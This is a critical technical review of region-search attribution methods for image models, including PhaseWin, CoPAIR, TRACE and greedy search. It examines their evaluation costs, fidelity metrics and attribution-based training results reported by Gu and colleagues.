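When the number of regions doubles from 50 to 100, PhaseWin's count in the detector table rises from 537 to 2,853 on MS COCO, a factor of 5.3. It rises by a factor of 5.4 on RefCOCO and 5.9 on LVIS. Linear growth would only double it. The count for plain greedy search grows by a factor of about four on MS COCO and LVIS, so these figures alone would suggest that PhaseWin scales worse.

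They don't test scaling properly, however, because Gu and colleagues changed two other settings along with the number of regions. Gu and colleagues increased the window from 16 to 32 and tightened the tolerance of the exit rule from 0.025 to 0.01. In the experiments, this rule compares the ratios of successive scores.

An appendix to the 2026 paper keeps both settings fixed, for correctly detected MS COCO objects with Grounding DINO:

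| Regions | Greedy evaluations | PhaseWin evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,548.8 | 536.8 |
| 64 | 4,132.7 | 706.5 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,192.7 |

Here, doubling the number of regions multiplies PhaseWin's count by 2.2, which is close to linear growth. Three sizes on one model and one dataset aren't enough to show whether the trend continues.

Gu and colleagues report no accuracy for these runs in the appendix. The Insertion AUC of 0.5141 on 100 regions comes from the larger window and the tighter tolerance, which needed 2.4 times as many evaluations as the run with fixed settings. They therefore show nearly linear growth and near-greedy accuracy on 100 regions in different runs. The run with fixed settings was probably less accurate, because Insertion AUC rises with the number of evaluations in their ablation. According to the supplement, results vary by 0.03 to 0.04 across the settings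 they tried, which is about the size of the gap between PhaseWin and greedy search on MS COCO.

Gu and colleagues also conclude from the captions that the number of evaluations PhaseWin needs depends on the number of features the model uses and not on the number of regions. Greedy search needed about 40% more evaluations on the smaller Qwen model, where the segmentation produced more regions, while PhaseWin needed about 1,400 on both models. But the two runs used different models as well as different segmentations, so a difference between the models could have hidden an effect of the regions.

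### Fewer candidates or fewer regions

A user who wants a cheaper search can also keep plain greedy search and cut the image into fewer regions. The detector results allow a direct comparison at similar cost:

| Dataset | Search | Evaluations | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | Greedy, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.5195 | 0.0375 |
| | PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.5141 | 0.0410 |
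| RefCOCO | Greedy, 50 regions | 2,291 | 0.7278 | 0.1240 |
| | PhaseWin, 100 regions | 3,383 | 0.7377 | 0.1529 |
| LVIS rare classes | Greedy, 50 regions | 2,545 | 0.3411 | 0.0265 |
| | PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,727 | 0.3363 | 0.0309 |

On MS COCO and LVIS, greedy search on 50 regions has better Insertion and Deletion AUC than PhaseWin and needs fewer evaluations. On RefCOCO, PhaseWin's Insertion AUC is 0.010 higher, but its Deletion AUC is worse and it needs almost 50% more evaluations. At around 2,500 evaluations, a full search on fewer regions seems the better choice for this detector, unless the user specifically needs smaller regions.

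Gu and colleagues don't compare PhaseWin with greedy search limited to the same number of evaluations. PhaseWin needs 537 evaluations for 50 regions, which would be enough for greedy search on about 22. On CLIP ViT-L/14, it uses 872, which would be enough for greedy search on 29 regions. It would also be enough for the first 12 selections from 41 regions, and a rule that takes little compute could rank the rest. Without these comparisons, the results don't show how much of PhaseWin's advantage comes from its phases and windows and how much a simpler way of reducing evaluations would also give.

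Fewer evaluations also don't always mean less time. If all the candidates of a search step fit into one batch, lazy greedy takes at least as many batches as plain greedy search, because it has to rescore at least one region at each step. The same applies to PhaseWin wherever it rescores and selects window candidates one at a time. Its savings matter most when the model is so large that a single scan takes several batches, or when a provider charges for each image. LiMA's times on ImageBind did fall roughly in line with the number of subsets, which suggests that this model was large enough to keep the graphics card busy.

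## Starting from a good first set of regions

PhaseWin and the other fast searches commit to regions as they go, so an early mistake stays in the ranking. In the four-region example, greedy search started with a and missed the best pair, b and d, because d adds little until b is visible. A search that first looks for several regions that work well together might avoid this problem, which scoring fewer candidates can't fix.

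Many users also need only a small set of regions, for example to show what supports one word of a caption. In their July 2026 paper on initialization, Gu and colleagues therefore treat a set of exactly k regions as an output in its own right. Of the two methods they propose, CoPAIR mainly provides a starting point for a full search, while TRACE's set can also serve as the finished explanation.

In the main experiments, both methods score a set by the model's response when only that set is visible, so scoring each set takes one model evaluation.

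### CoPAIR

CoPAIR (Coarse Pairwise Attribution Initializer with Release) starts from an observation about PhaseWin, which does worst when superpixels split the evidence into fragments that look unimportant separately. CoPAIR joins neighbouring fragments before it compares them:

1. Cluster the n fine regions by position into about 2√n groups, which is 16 groups for 64 regions.
2. Score each group alone and keep the best ones, 14 in this case.
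3. Score every pair of these groups and take the best pair. If the best single group scores at least 0.1 and the pair beats it by less than 0.05, take the single group instead.
4. If the winner still scores below 0.1, add the one further group that raises its score most.
5. Order the winner's fine regions greedily. Keep the shortest prefix that reaches 80% of the winner's score, and release the other regions to the search that follows.

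Suppose the winning pair contains eight fine regions and scores 0.90 (invented figures), so the prefix has to reach 0.72. If adding the first three regions one at a time gives scores of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.75, CoPAIR keeps those three and releases the other five. Greedy search or PhaseWin then ranks these five together with all the regions outside the pair.

With 64 regions, steps 2 and 3 evaluate 16 + 91 = 107 sets. A pair of groups contains eight fine regions on average, and ordering them takes another 36 evaluations. The total is 143, close to the average of 142 that Gu and colleagues report for one of their models.

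CoPAIR can find a head and a tail that matter only together, because it tests nearly every pair of groups. It assumes that interactions among three or more groups are small at this stage. It also forms its groups by position alone, so they can mix parts of the object with background, which is why Gu and colleagues don't regard them as a minimal explanation.

### TRACE

TRACE (Top-k Region Attribution via Cross-Entropy) searches sets of fine regions directly. It adapts the cross-entropy method, an optimisation technique that samples candidates at random, keeps the best and makes similar candidates more likely in the next round. Each region i has a number θ_i that controls how often TRACE draws it. All these numbers start at zero, and each round has four steps:

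1. Draw M sets of exactly k regions. Within a set, draw the regions one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ_i).
2. Score every set and keep the top fifth, called the elite.
3. For each region, find the share p_i of elite sets that contain it, and mix in a little of the uniform rate: q_i = 0.95 p_i + 0.05 k/n.
4. Update θ_i to 0.3 θ_i + 0.7 ln(q_i / (1 − q_i)).

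The mixing in step 3 keeps every region's chance above zero. After R rounds, TRACE returns the best set it has scored in any round. The defaults are R = 5 and M = 32, with k = 8 for ImageNet and k = 10 for questions about images. These defaults give seven elite sets per round.

Here is one round with six regions, k = 3 and only four samples, of which the top two form the elite (the scores are invented):

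| Set drawn | Score | Elite? |
|---|---|---|
| beak, wing, sky | 0.60 | yes |
| beak, tail, leaves | 0.55 | yes |
| wing, branch, leaves | 0.30 | no |
| tail, branch, sky | 0.20 | no |

The beak is in both elite sets, the branch is in neither, and each of the other regions is in one. The update gives:

| Region | p_i | q_i | New θ_i | exp(θ_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 0.975 | 2.56 | 13.0 |
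| Wing, tail, leaves, sky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Branch | 0 | 0.025 | −2.56 | 0.08 |

Suppose the best set is the beak, wing and tail, which TRACE has not drawn yet. Its chance of being picked on each draw has risen from 5% (1 in 20) to about 16%.

The update can also lead the search away from the best set. In the four-region example, suppose the first round misses the best pair, b and d, and the elite consists of ac (0.80) and bc (0.70). Region d appears in neither, so the chance of drawing b and d together falls from 17% to less than 0.1%. Such a miss is unlikely in this example, because 32 samples would almost certainly include the best of six pairs. It is much more likely when TRACE samples 160 of the about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight from 64 regions.

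### The cost of a set and of a full ordering

TRACE scores at most R × M sets, or 160 with the defaults, however many regions the image has. If it draws the same set twice, it reuses the stored score. The sets within a round can run as one batch, so a machine that handles 32 images at a time needs five batches.

A fixed number of samples may not work equally well for every n. With 100 regions there are about 186 billion sets of eight, 42 times as many as with 64, but there are still only 160 samples.

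For a full ordering, TRACE orders its set greedily, keeps a prefix by CoPAIR's 80% rule and passes the remaining regions to greedy search or PhaseWin. If greedy search takes over after r selections, a two-sided score requires (n − r)(n − r + 1) further evaluations. With 64 regions and all eight of TRACE's regions kept, greedy search needs 56 × 57 = 3,192. On 100 photographs, Gu and colleagues report an average total of 3,733 evaluations for TRACE followed by greedy search, 9% fewer than the 4,112 for greedy search alone. The difference suggests that TRACE usually keeps about five of its eight regions. The total still grows with the square of n.

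### What the recovery analysis proves

Gu and colleagues analyse the chance that TRACE finds a set scoring at least some fraction of the best possible score for k regions, for example 80%. If p_r is the chance that a single draw in round r gives such a set, they bound the chance of finding at least one by

1 − (1 − p_1)^M × … × (1 − p_R)^M

If p_r is 0.5% in every round, the default 160 draws have a 55% chance of success. If p_r is 1%, the chance is 80%. If p_r starts at 0.5% and its odds grow by half after each round, the chance is 88%.

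Gu and colleagues assume this growth in the odds but don't measure it. The four-region example shows that an update can reduce the odds. Without growth, the formula describes ordinary random sampling, so the analysis doesn't prove that TRACE does better than drawing 160 sets at random.

They also derive a lower bound on p_r by assuming that regions form blocks of evidence, as in their PhaseWin paper. This assumption conflicts with a two-sided score but can hold for the one-sided score that TRACE uses. It still requires that showing evidence from a new block never lowers the block part of the score, and this condition may fail if the new block supports another class.

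As a rough guide to what 160 draws can find, suppose a good set of eight must include two particular regions out of 64. A uniform draw of eight contains both with a probability of 1.4%, so the probability that at least one of 160 draws does is 89%. For three particular regions, it is only 19%. TRACE should therefore find important pairs fairly reliably, but finding larger combinations depends on the updates working.

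### Results on ImageNet

Gu and colleagues divided each photograph into about 64 superpixels and ran greedy search and PhaseWin with and without the two initialisers. The table covers correctly classified photographs. Each cell gives Insertion AUC, Deletion AUC and total evaluations, including those used by the initialiser:

| Search | CLIP ViT-L/14 (100 photographs) | CLIP ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 |
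|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.8386 / 0.1081 / 4,112 | 0.6677 / 0.0462 / 4,080 | 0.8407 / 0.1301 / 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.8652 / 0.1245 / 3,653 | 0.7038 / 0.0746 / 3,390 | 0.8394 / 0.1451 / 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.8718 / 0.1197 / 3,733 | 0.6852 / 0.0718 / 3,580 | 0.8478 / 0.1420 / 3,730 |
| PhaseWin | – | 0.5691 / 0.0500 / 1,790 | 0.8043 / 0.1483 / 1,750 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | – | 0.6688 / 0.0783 / 1,670 | 0.8145 / 0.1630 / 1,490 |
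| TRACE, then PhaseWin | – | 0.6376 / 0.0750 / 1,760 | 0.8214 / 0.1581 / 1,520 |

TRACE raises the Insertion AUC of greedy search from 0.8431 to 0.8679 on the full sample for CLIP ViT-L/14. Insertion AUC improves in nearly every comparison, and the total number of evaluations falls. The most useful result may be that CoPAIR with PhaseWin matches the Insertion AUC of plain greedy search on CLIP ResNet-101 with about 40% of the evaluations.

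But Deletion AUC gets worse in every comparison, which suggests that the initialisers improve Insertion AUC partly by worsening Deletion AUC. Their one-sided score rewards only a high Insertion AUC, whereas the evaluation counts imply that greedy search uses a two-sided score.

Insertion AUC minus Deletion AUC is a rough combined measure. By this measure, TRACE improves greedy search by 0.022 on CLIP ViT-L/14 but worsens it by 0.008 on CLIP ResNet-101 and by 0.005 on ResNet-101. CoPAIR changes it by +0.010, +0.008 and −0.016 on the same three models, in that order. Gu and colleagues don't report a greedy search that uses the one-sided score throughout, so it's unclear how much of the Insertion gain comes from a better first set and how much from the change of score.

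### Do the updates help?

The ablations on the 100 photographs vary the number of rounds and samples:

| Rounds × samples | Sets drawn | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 32 | 0.8456 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 0.8408 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 0.8539 |
| 3 × 32 | 96 | 0.8632 |
| 5 × 32 | 160 | 0.8718 |
| 8 × 32 | 256 | 0.8733 |
| 5 × 64 | 320 | 0.8734 |

Insertion AUC rises with the total number of sets drawn but hardly changes beyond 160. The first row is pure random sampling, because its single round ends before any update can affect a draw. It scores slightly higher than five rounds of eight, even though it draws fewer sets. Eight samples may be too few for a useful update, so this result doesn't show that updating is useless. The default setting should be compared with a single round of 160 random sets, but Gu and colleagues don't include that comparison.

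The choice of k has little effect on the insertion AUC of the full ordering, which is 0.8683 with k = 4, 0.8718 with k = 8 and 0.8612 with k = 16. The selected regions change much more. On average, the first four regions of the eight-region set share only 43% of their members with the set TRACE finds for k = 4. Several different sets may support the prediction about equally well, or the random search may stop at different ones. Gu and colleagues say that results vary little between runs, but they use one random seed, so the overlap between two runs with the same k is unknown.

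### Comparison with a prior saliency map

A prior saliency map also gives the search some initial guidance, but usually requires more evaluations if the model is a black box. CoPAIR needs roughly 140 evaluations and TRACE about 160, compared with 1,536 for HSIC-Attribution and 5,000 for RISE in the PhaseWin experiments.

They also differ in which mistakes the search can undo. In SMDL-Attribution, the search can't split a region that the prior put together badly. CoPAIR and TRACE leave the fine regions intact, and the search can still select any region they release. But the regions they keep stay at the front of the ranking even if the search would have put them last.

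Gu and colleagues tested the effect of a bad start by giving greedy search random sets of eight regions on the same 100 photographs. Insertion AUC fell from 0.8386 to between 0.8248 and 0.8268. The loss is small, probably because the kept regions are only a small part of the 64-region ranking. It would matter more to someone who looks only at the first few regions.

They also started greedy search from a continuous mask, which gives each region a weight between hidden and visible. They optimised the weights for a two-sided score and then turned the mask into a set of regions. This is closer to starting from a saliency map. The best of three variants reached 0.8210, below even the random sets. The result covers only one way of making such a mask, so it doesn't rule out a useful start from HSIC-Attribution or RISE.

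When TRACE returns its set as the final explanation, no later search can add a missing region. The user also has to choose k in advance. Greedy search with a one-sided score would need 484 evaluations to select eight of 64 regions, about three times as many as TRACE. Gu and colleagues don't report how often TRACE's set scores higher than greedy search's first k regions, which would be the most direct test of whether TRACE finds combinations that greedy search misses.

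### Repairing wrong answers with one set

The main test of TRACE's sets as a finished output uses RePOPE, a version of the POPE benchmark with corrected labels. Its yes-or-no questions ask whether an object is in an image. The test follows the protocol in Chen and colleagues' EAGLE paper, taking questions that the model answered wrongly and searching for regions that support the correct answer. If the model said "yes" when the object was absent, the search maximises the probability that its answer begins with "no".

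Chen and colleagues removed regions until the model changed its answer. In one of their examples, a model missed a spoon that was partly covered by a fork, and recognised it once they hid the head of the fork. Gu and colleagues instead showed the model only the selected regions. TRACE selects ten of about 64 regions, so it hides roughly 84% of the image. A case counts as repaired if the model now gives the correct answer.

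They used 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, another model that answers questions about images:

| Method | Sets tried per case | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | every prefix | 69.63% | 68.33% |
| IGOS++ | every prefix | 72.59% | 70.33% |
| Greedy search | every prefix | 99.26% | 99.33% |
| CoPAIR | one | 84.44% | 82.67% |
| TRACE | one | 94.44% | 96.00% |

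LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ are gradient-based attribution methods. The first three methods rank all the regions, and a case counts as repaired if any prefix of the ranking produces the correct answer. TRACE has only one attempt, yet it repairs 255 of the 270 cases for Qwen and 288 of the 300 for LLaVA.

Greedy search repairs more cases than TRACE, but Gu and colleagues leave it out of the comparison in the main text and report it in an appendix. It needs over 4,000 evaluations per case, about 25 times as many as TRACE, and can try dozens of prefixes. With at most 10% of the regions visible, greedy search repairs 71% of the Qwen cases and 67% of the LLaVA cases. TRACE shows about 16% of the regions, so its repair rates aren't directly comparable with these. Gu and colleagues don't report the repair rate for greedy search's first ten regions, which would be directly comparable.

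TRACE can't repair a model's mistakes in use by itself, because someone has to know that the answer is wrong before the search can aim for the opposite one. Some repairs may also be easy. When the model has wrongly said that an object is present, hiding most of the image could be enough to make it say "no". Gu and colleagues don't report separate repair rates for wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, or the repair rate for ten regions chosen at random.

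## Whether the selected regions are what the model relies on

When TRACE corrects a wrong answer by showing a model ten regions, the result shows how the model responds to that masked image, but not whether it used those regions when it saw the whole photograph. A bird classifier might rely on the wings in the full picture and still recognise the species from the beak when everything else is black. Most of the evidence for greedy search doesn't address this difference, because it comes from Insertion and Deletion AUC, which also measure responses to altered images.

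### Judging the search by its own score

A search on the two-sided score comes close to optimising Insertion and Deletion AUC directly. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling greedy search "the strongest raw optimizer" for this test.

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, the same run produces the ranking and tests it. The search goes from a black image to the full one and logs the two sides of the score at each step. The areas under the resulting curves are the Insertion and Deletion AUC. A ranking can do well on this test because its regions matter to the model, or because the search tried hundreds of masked images and kept the ones that happened to score best, and the AUC can't distinguish between these explanations.

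This is a problem when people treat a high score as evidence of what the model relies on. *Where Not to Learn*, for example, gives the search's insertion and deletion results as its reason for using the selected regions as a training signal. It isn't a problem for someone who only wants a small set of regions that keeps the classifier confident, because the score measures exactly that.

### μ-fidelity

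The search doesn't optimise μ-fidelity, which Gu and colleagues take from Fel and colleagues (2021). To measure it, one hides many random sets of parts, all of the same size, and computes

μ-fidelity = correlation between (summed importance of the hidden set S) and (G(V) − G(V∖S))

The second quantity is the drop in the model's response when S is hidden. A value of 1 would mean that the importance values predict the drops perfectly, up to scale. The results for the two CLIP models are:

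| Method | ViT-L/14, Insertion AUC | ViT-L/14, μ-fidelity | ResNet-101, Insertion AUC | ResNet-101, μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.4404 | 0.1881 | 0.3495 | 0.2076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4213 | 0.1887 | 0.3540 | 0.2054 |
| IGOS++ | 0.5224 | 0.1792 | 0.2871 | 0.2219 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.6488 | 0.1595 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.1509 | 0.4627 | 0.1733 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.6755 | 0.1600 | 0.4405 | 0.1835 |
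| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1743 | 0.6525 | 0.2101 |

On this measure, greedy search loses the large lead it had on Insertion AUC. On ViT-L/14 it does worse than plain gradients, even though its Insertion AUC is about twice as high. On the CLIP ResNet-101 it does slightly better than plain gradients but worse than IGOS++, the method with the lowest Insertion AUC. It still beats both sampling methods, RISE and HSIC-Attribution, on both models, but by much less than it did on Insertion AUC.

 

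These figures are not enough reason to choose a gradient method. On the CLIP ResNet-101, μ-fidelity ranks the five non-search methods in exactly the reverse order of Insertion AUC, and on ViT-L/14 the two rankings are nearly opposite. The values are also all low. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the drops, and the best value in the table accounts for only about 5%.

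The invented bird shows how a sensible ranking can get a poor μ-fidelity. Suppose a search ranks the beak first, then the left wing, then the right wing, and these get importance values of 3, 2 and 1:

| Hidden | Summed importance | Drop in response |
|---|---|---|
| Left wing | 2 | 0.05 |
| Right wing | 1 | 0.05 |
| Beak | 3 | 0.20 |
| Both wings | 3 | 0.40 |
| Left wing and beak | 5 | 0.30 |
| Right wing and beak | 4 | 0.30 |

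The correlation is +0.87 when the test hides one region at a time, but −0.87 when it hides two at a time, because hiding both wings removes the yellow bar completely. The ranking is the same in both cases and starts with the best pair. μ-fidelity adds up separate importance values, so it has the same difficulty with redundant regions as a saliency map.

### Masked images and the training data

Keeping five of 41 regions leaves 88% of the photograph black. Such images are rare in classifiers' training data, so high confidence may come from an accident of the mask, such as an outline that resembles some object. A search is more prone to this than RISE because it keeps the highest-scoring masked image it finds, while RISE averages over thousands of masks.

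In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021), Carter and colleagues found that classifiers for small photographs stayed confident when 95% of the pixels were hidden and people could recognise nothing in the rest. They also found that models trained only on such leftover pixels could reach high test accuracy. The pixels therefore carried a real statistical signal, and regions that look meaningless to a person may still be what the model uses.

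In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal argued that a text classifier's response to inputs unlike its training data depends partly on chance factors, such as its random starting weights. An explanation built from those responses therefore also depends on those factors. As a remedy, they included inputs with missing parts in the training data.

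The confidence term in *Less is More* was meant to deal with this problem, but it can show at most that a masked image resembles the data used to train the second network, which computes the term. Later methods weight such a term differently. LiMA gives its version a weight of only 0.05, while *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* weights its version as heavily as the other two terms in its score.

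The fill colour can also affect the ranking. SMDL-Attribution paints hidden patches black. If the bird is black, hiding part of it barely changes the image, and the search may rank that part low even if the classifier depends on it. A grey fill would properly remove that part but might leave a grey silhouette of the bird.

One could check for both effects by searching with one filler for the hidden area and testing with another. When the filler changes from black to blur, regions that contain real evidence should keep most of their Insertion AUC, while regions that work because of their black outline should lose it. μ-fidelity can't replace this check because it also hides parts of the image.

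Early in the search, these problems affect the second side of the two-sided score less, because the photograph is still nearly complete. An early drop in confidence is therefore better evidence of reliance than high confidence on a few regions, though this test can miss regions whose information is duplicated elsewhere in the photograph.

### Searching for a class the model rejected

On photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, greedy search raised the true class's score to an average peak of 0.74. Gu and colleagues interpret such results as recovering evidence in the image that the model underuses. Another possibility is that a search over hundreds of masked images can raise the scores of many classes, including ones the photograph contains no evidence for.

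Their tables allow a rough estimate of the starting point. Every insertion curve ends with the complete photograph, so its peak can't be lower than the confidence on that photograph. The lowest average peak of any method is therefore an upper limit on the average confidence in the complete image:

| Classifier | True class, complete photograph | Greedy peak within half the image | Greedy peak overall |
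|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | at most 0.317 | 0.7161 | 0.7425 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | at most 0.183 | 0.4184 | 0.4802 |
| ResNet-101 | at most 0.247 | 0.6414 | 0.6606 |

The search more than doubles confidence in the true class on all three classifiers, and most of the rise comes by the time half the image has been selected. These figures are consistent with both explanations.

Running the same search for random classes would help show how much of the 0.74 comes from the search itself. For each misclassified photograph, one would pick a class that is neither the true one nor the model's choice, run the search for it and record the peak. If random classes peaked at around 0.05, the 0.74 would be good evidence that the photographs contain support for their true classes. If they reached 0.60, most of the 0.74 would come from the search.

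However, a random class would start at a disadvantage. With 1,000 classes, those that are neither true nor predicted have an average probability of at most 0.001 on the complete photograph, while the true class's probability is often close to the predicted class's. A fairer second control would use a false class whose probability on the complete photograph is close to the true class's. If the true class still reached a higher peak, its starting probability couldn't explain the difference.

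The classification experiments by Gu and colleagues use the correct prediction, the wrong prediction and the missed true class as targets, so they don't include either control. Running one control on 200 photographs would take roughly 350,000 evaluations, at about 1,756 per search. That is a tenth of the number they used for the true class on this one model.

A related control replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. If the search still selected much the same regions, they would reflect the structure of the image more than anything the model had learned. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* includes a check of this kind on Grad-ECLIP maps, which change visibly, but that result doesn't show how the search would behave.

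### What interventions and object boxes add

An advantage of region search is that each score comes from an intervention, which changes the image and measures the model's output, whereas a gradient only estimates the effect of a tiny change. If a classifier gives a masked photograph a score of 0.90, that alone shows that the visible regions are sufficient for 0.90 with that filler. The RePOPE repairs are interventions of the same kind.

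But an intervention that shows a set of regions is sufficient for a prediction does not show that the model depends on that set in the complete photograph. Several different sets can be sufficient for the same prediction, and the model need not depend on all of them. Showing dependence requires changing the regions in the complete photograph and seeing the prediction change.

Supporters can also point to localisation, which means how well an explanation agrees with the position of the object. The Point Game usually counts a hit when the most important point lies inside the object's box. Its energy version measures the share of the total importance that falls inside the box. Gu and colleagues report both for objects that Grounding DINO detects correctly. Each cell gives the Point Game first and the energy version second:

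| Method | MS COCO | RefCOCO | LVIS, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1746 / 0.1463 | 0.2380 / 0.2171 | 0.1151 / 0.0941 |
| ODAM | 0.5431 / 0.2034 | 0.6320 / 0.3529 | 0.6061 / 0.2050 |
| RISE | 0.9497 / 0.1850 | 0.9400 / 0.2870 | 0.9697 / 0.1462 |
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 0.9841 / 0.2046 | 0.9580 / 0.3738 | 0.9939 / 0.1439 |

Greedy search has the best Point Game score on all three datasets. This is more independent evidence than Insertion AUC, because the search doesn't use how much of its selection lies inside the box. But RISE is only 0.02 to 0.03 behind. On the energy version of Point Game, greedy search is clearly behind ODAM, a gradient-based method designed for detectors, on LVIS and about level with it on MS COCO.

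The detector's task also makes a high score more likely, because the response includes the overlap between the predicted and target boxes, and a detector can hardly place a box accurately unless some of the object is visible. For a classifier, agreement with a box is even weaker evidence, because a correct explanation of a model that recognises cars by the road would get a low score.

Some versions of the Point Game are also easy to satisfy. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* counts a hit when the smallest set of regions that gives a confidence above 0.8 overlaps any part of the object's box. In its ablation, the version with the highest score, 0.9220, selects regions that cover 81% of the image on average, which is enough to overlap almost any box.

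### Training a model to use the object

If the selected regions had nothing to do with a model's decisions, penalising the model for them should do little for its accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Where Not to Learn*, first released in February 2026 and since revised, trains classifiers in this way, using masks that outline the object in each training image. Every tenth training step includes the following:

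1. Take the photographs that the model classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75, and cut each into 50 regions.
2. Search for up to ten regions, stopping once they give a confidence above 0.8.
3. If the first region lies outside the object's mask, add its two-sided score to the training loss.
4. For every later region outside the mask, add its marginal gain, if positive.

If the search selects a branch first, the penalty trains the model to respond less to the branch alone and more to the photograph without it. If the search selects the beak and then the branch, the second penalty applies. It holds the beak's score fixed, so it can reduce the branch's gain only by lowering the score for the beak and branch together. The method can therefore also weaken the model's response to a set of regions that includes part of the bird.

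The masks give the model extra information, so an improvement over ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't show that the search helped. The study therefore includes two controls that use the same masks without any attribution. One randomly removes backgrounds, and the other, Mixed-Rand, pastes objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs, averaged over three training runs:

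| Dataset and model | Fine-tuning | Background removal | Mixed-Rand | Attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 0.6161 | 0.6435 | 0.6478 | 0.6543 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 0.5382 | 0.5745 | 0.5876 | 0.5806 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 0.4116 | 0.5629 | 0.5591 | 0.5590 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 0.7905 | 0.8005 | 0.8062 | 0.7984 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 0.7905 | 0.7694 | 0.7489 | 0.7944 |
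| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 0.7030 | 0.7076 | 0.6913 | 0.7314 |

The attribution penalty beats fine-tuning in all six rows but beats both controls in only three. The averages are 0.642 for fine-tuning, 0.676 for background removal and 0.686 for the attribution penalty, so background removal alone achieves about three quarters of the penalty's improvement over fine-tuning. The penalty's clearest result is with ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S, where it leads the better control by 0.024. It also leads both controls with the ViT on ImageNet-S, but mainly because they made that model worse.

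The study also tests the trained models with attribution methods that were not used in training. For ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, the Point Game score rises from 40.3% to 46.0% with RISE and from 37.9% to 48.9% with Grad-CAM. Across three models and two such methods, the score improves in five of six cases, although for CLIP it changes by about one point or less. The ResNet result suggests that the training changed more than the output of the search.

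*Where Not to Learn* cautions that agreement with the masks doesn't prove causal reliance. A more direct test would place the same bird on different backgrounds instead of using masked images. If the penalty has reduced the model's reliance on branches, changing the background should alter its predictions less often than before.

A smaller experiment applies the penalty to a model that operates an Android phone by choosing where to tap. The reported results are:

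| Training | Successful taps | Point Game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.61% | 0.8153 |
| Fine-tuning with the area outside the target obscured | 86.15% | 0.8462 |
| Reinforcement learning on tap success | 87.69% | 0.7692 |
| Attribution penalty | 89.23% | 0.8615 |

All these figures match whole numbers out of 65, which suggests a test set of 65 tasks. The penalty would then have led to 58 successful taps, compared with 57 for reinforcement learning and 55 for ordinary fine-tuning. With one training run per method, these differences could easily be chance, and the study describes the experiment as preliminary. The drop in the Point Game under reinforcement learning would be three tasks, so it is also weak evidence that performance can improve without localisation improving.

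### Training a model to use the same regions after a change

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, from July 2026, needs no object masks. It starts from the idea that a model should use the same parts of an object after someone flips or rotates the photograph. For a photograph that the model classifies correctly and confidently, the method searches for a small set of regions that gives the predicted class a probability of 0.7. It then transforms the photograph and penalises the model in two cases:

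- at any search step, another region scores higher than the one that corresponds to the original choice, or beats it by too small a margin;
- the corresponding set of regions doesn't reach the probability of 0.7, plus a margin.

To limit computation, the method uses only 16 regions, considers four candidates at a time and applies the penalty once every 20 training steps. An epoch of training still takes 5.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training.

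On ImageNet-100 with a ViT-B/16 classifier, the overlap between the regions selected before and after a flip rises from 0.14 to 0.27, measured with a penalty for very large selections. Insertion AUC rises from 0.4496 to 0.6840 and Deletion AUC falls from 0.1363 to 0.0515, while accuracy falls only from 93.60% to 93.32%.

The training would probably produce several of these gains regardless of what the model relies on in a complete photograph, because it rewards high confidence on a few visible regions, as Insertion AUC does. The model may only have learned to classify mostly black images. Hase and colleagues recommended similar training to make such images less foreign to a model. Learning this could make later explanations more trustworthy, but it would not show that the model now uses different evidence in ordinary photographs.

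The results on ViT-B/16 are less favourable when measured with Grad-ECLIP, which the training did not use on this model. Grad-ECLIP's Point Game score falls from 0.8664 to 0.8638, and its energy-based Point Game score rises from 0.7400 to 0.7497. With the search used in training, the Point Game score rises from 0.8244 to 0.8906 and the energy-based score from 0.5508 to 0.6829. On the larger ViT-L/16, Grad-ECLIP's Point Game score improves clearly, from 0.4906 to 0.5594, but a rival training method based on gradient maps does slightly better.

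Accuracy on transformed photographs is the best evidence here, because it doesn't depend on any attribution method:

| Photographs | ResNet-50, baseline → with the penalty | ConvNeXt-B, baseline → with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.34% → 80.22% | 83.75% → 83.45% |
| Crop | 72.58% → 72.61% | 78.07% → 77.94% |
| Rotation | 67.65% → 68.34% | 75.38% → 75.22% |
| Affine | 77.82% → 78.45% | 80.04% → 80.83% |
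| Scaling | 75.82% → 76.67% | 78.89% → 79.71% |

Six of the eight results on transformed photographs improve, by at most 0.85 points. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of this is chance. The preprint also claims gains on every transformation for ViT-B, but the table it cites has no such results, and the text still contains drafting notes about missing support.

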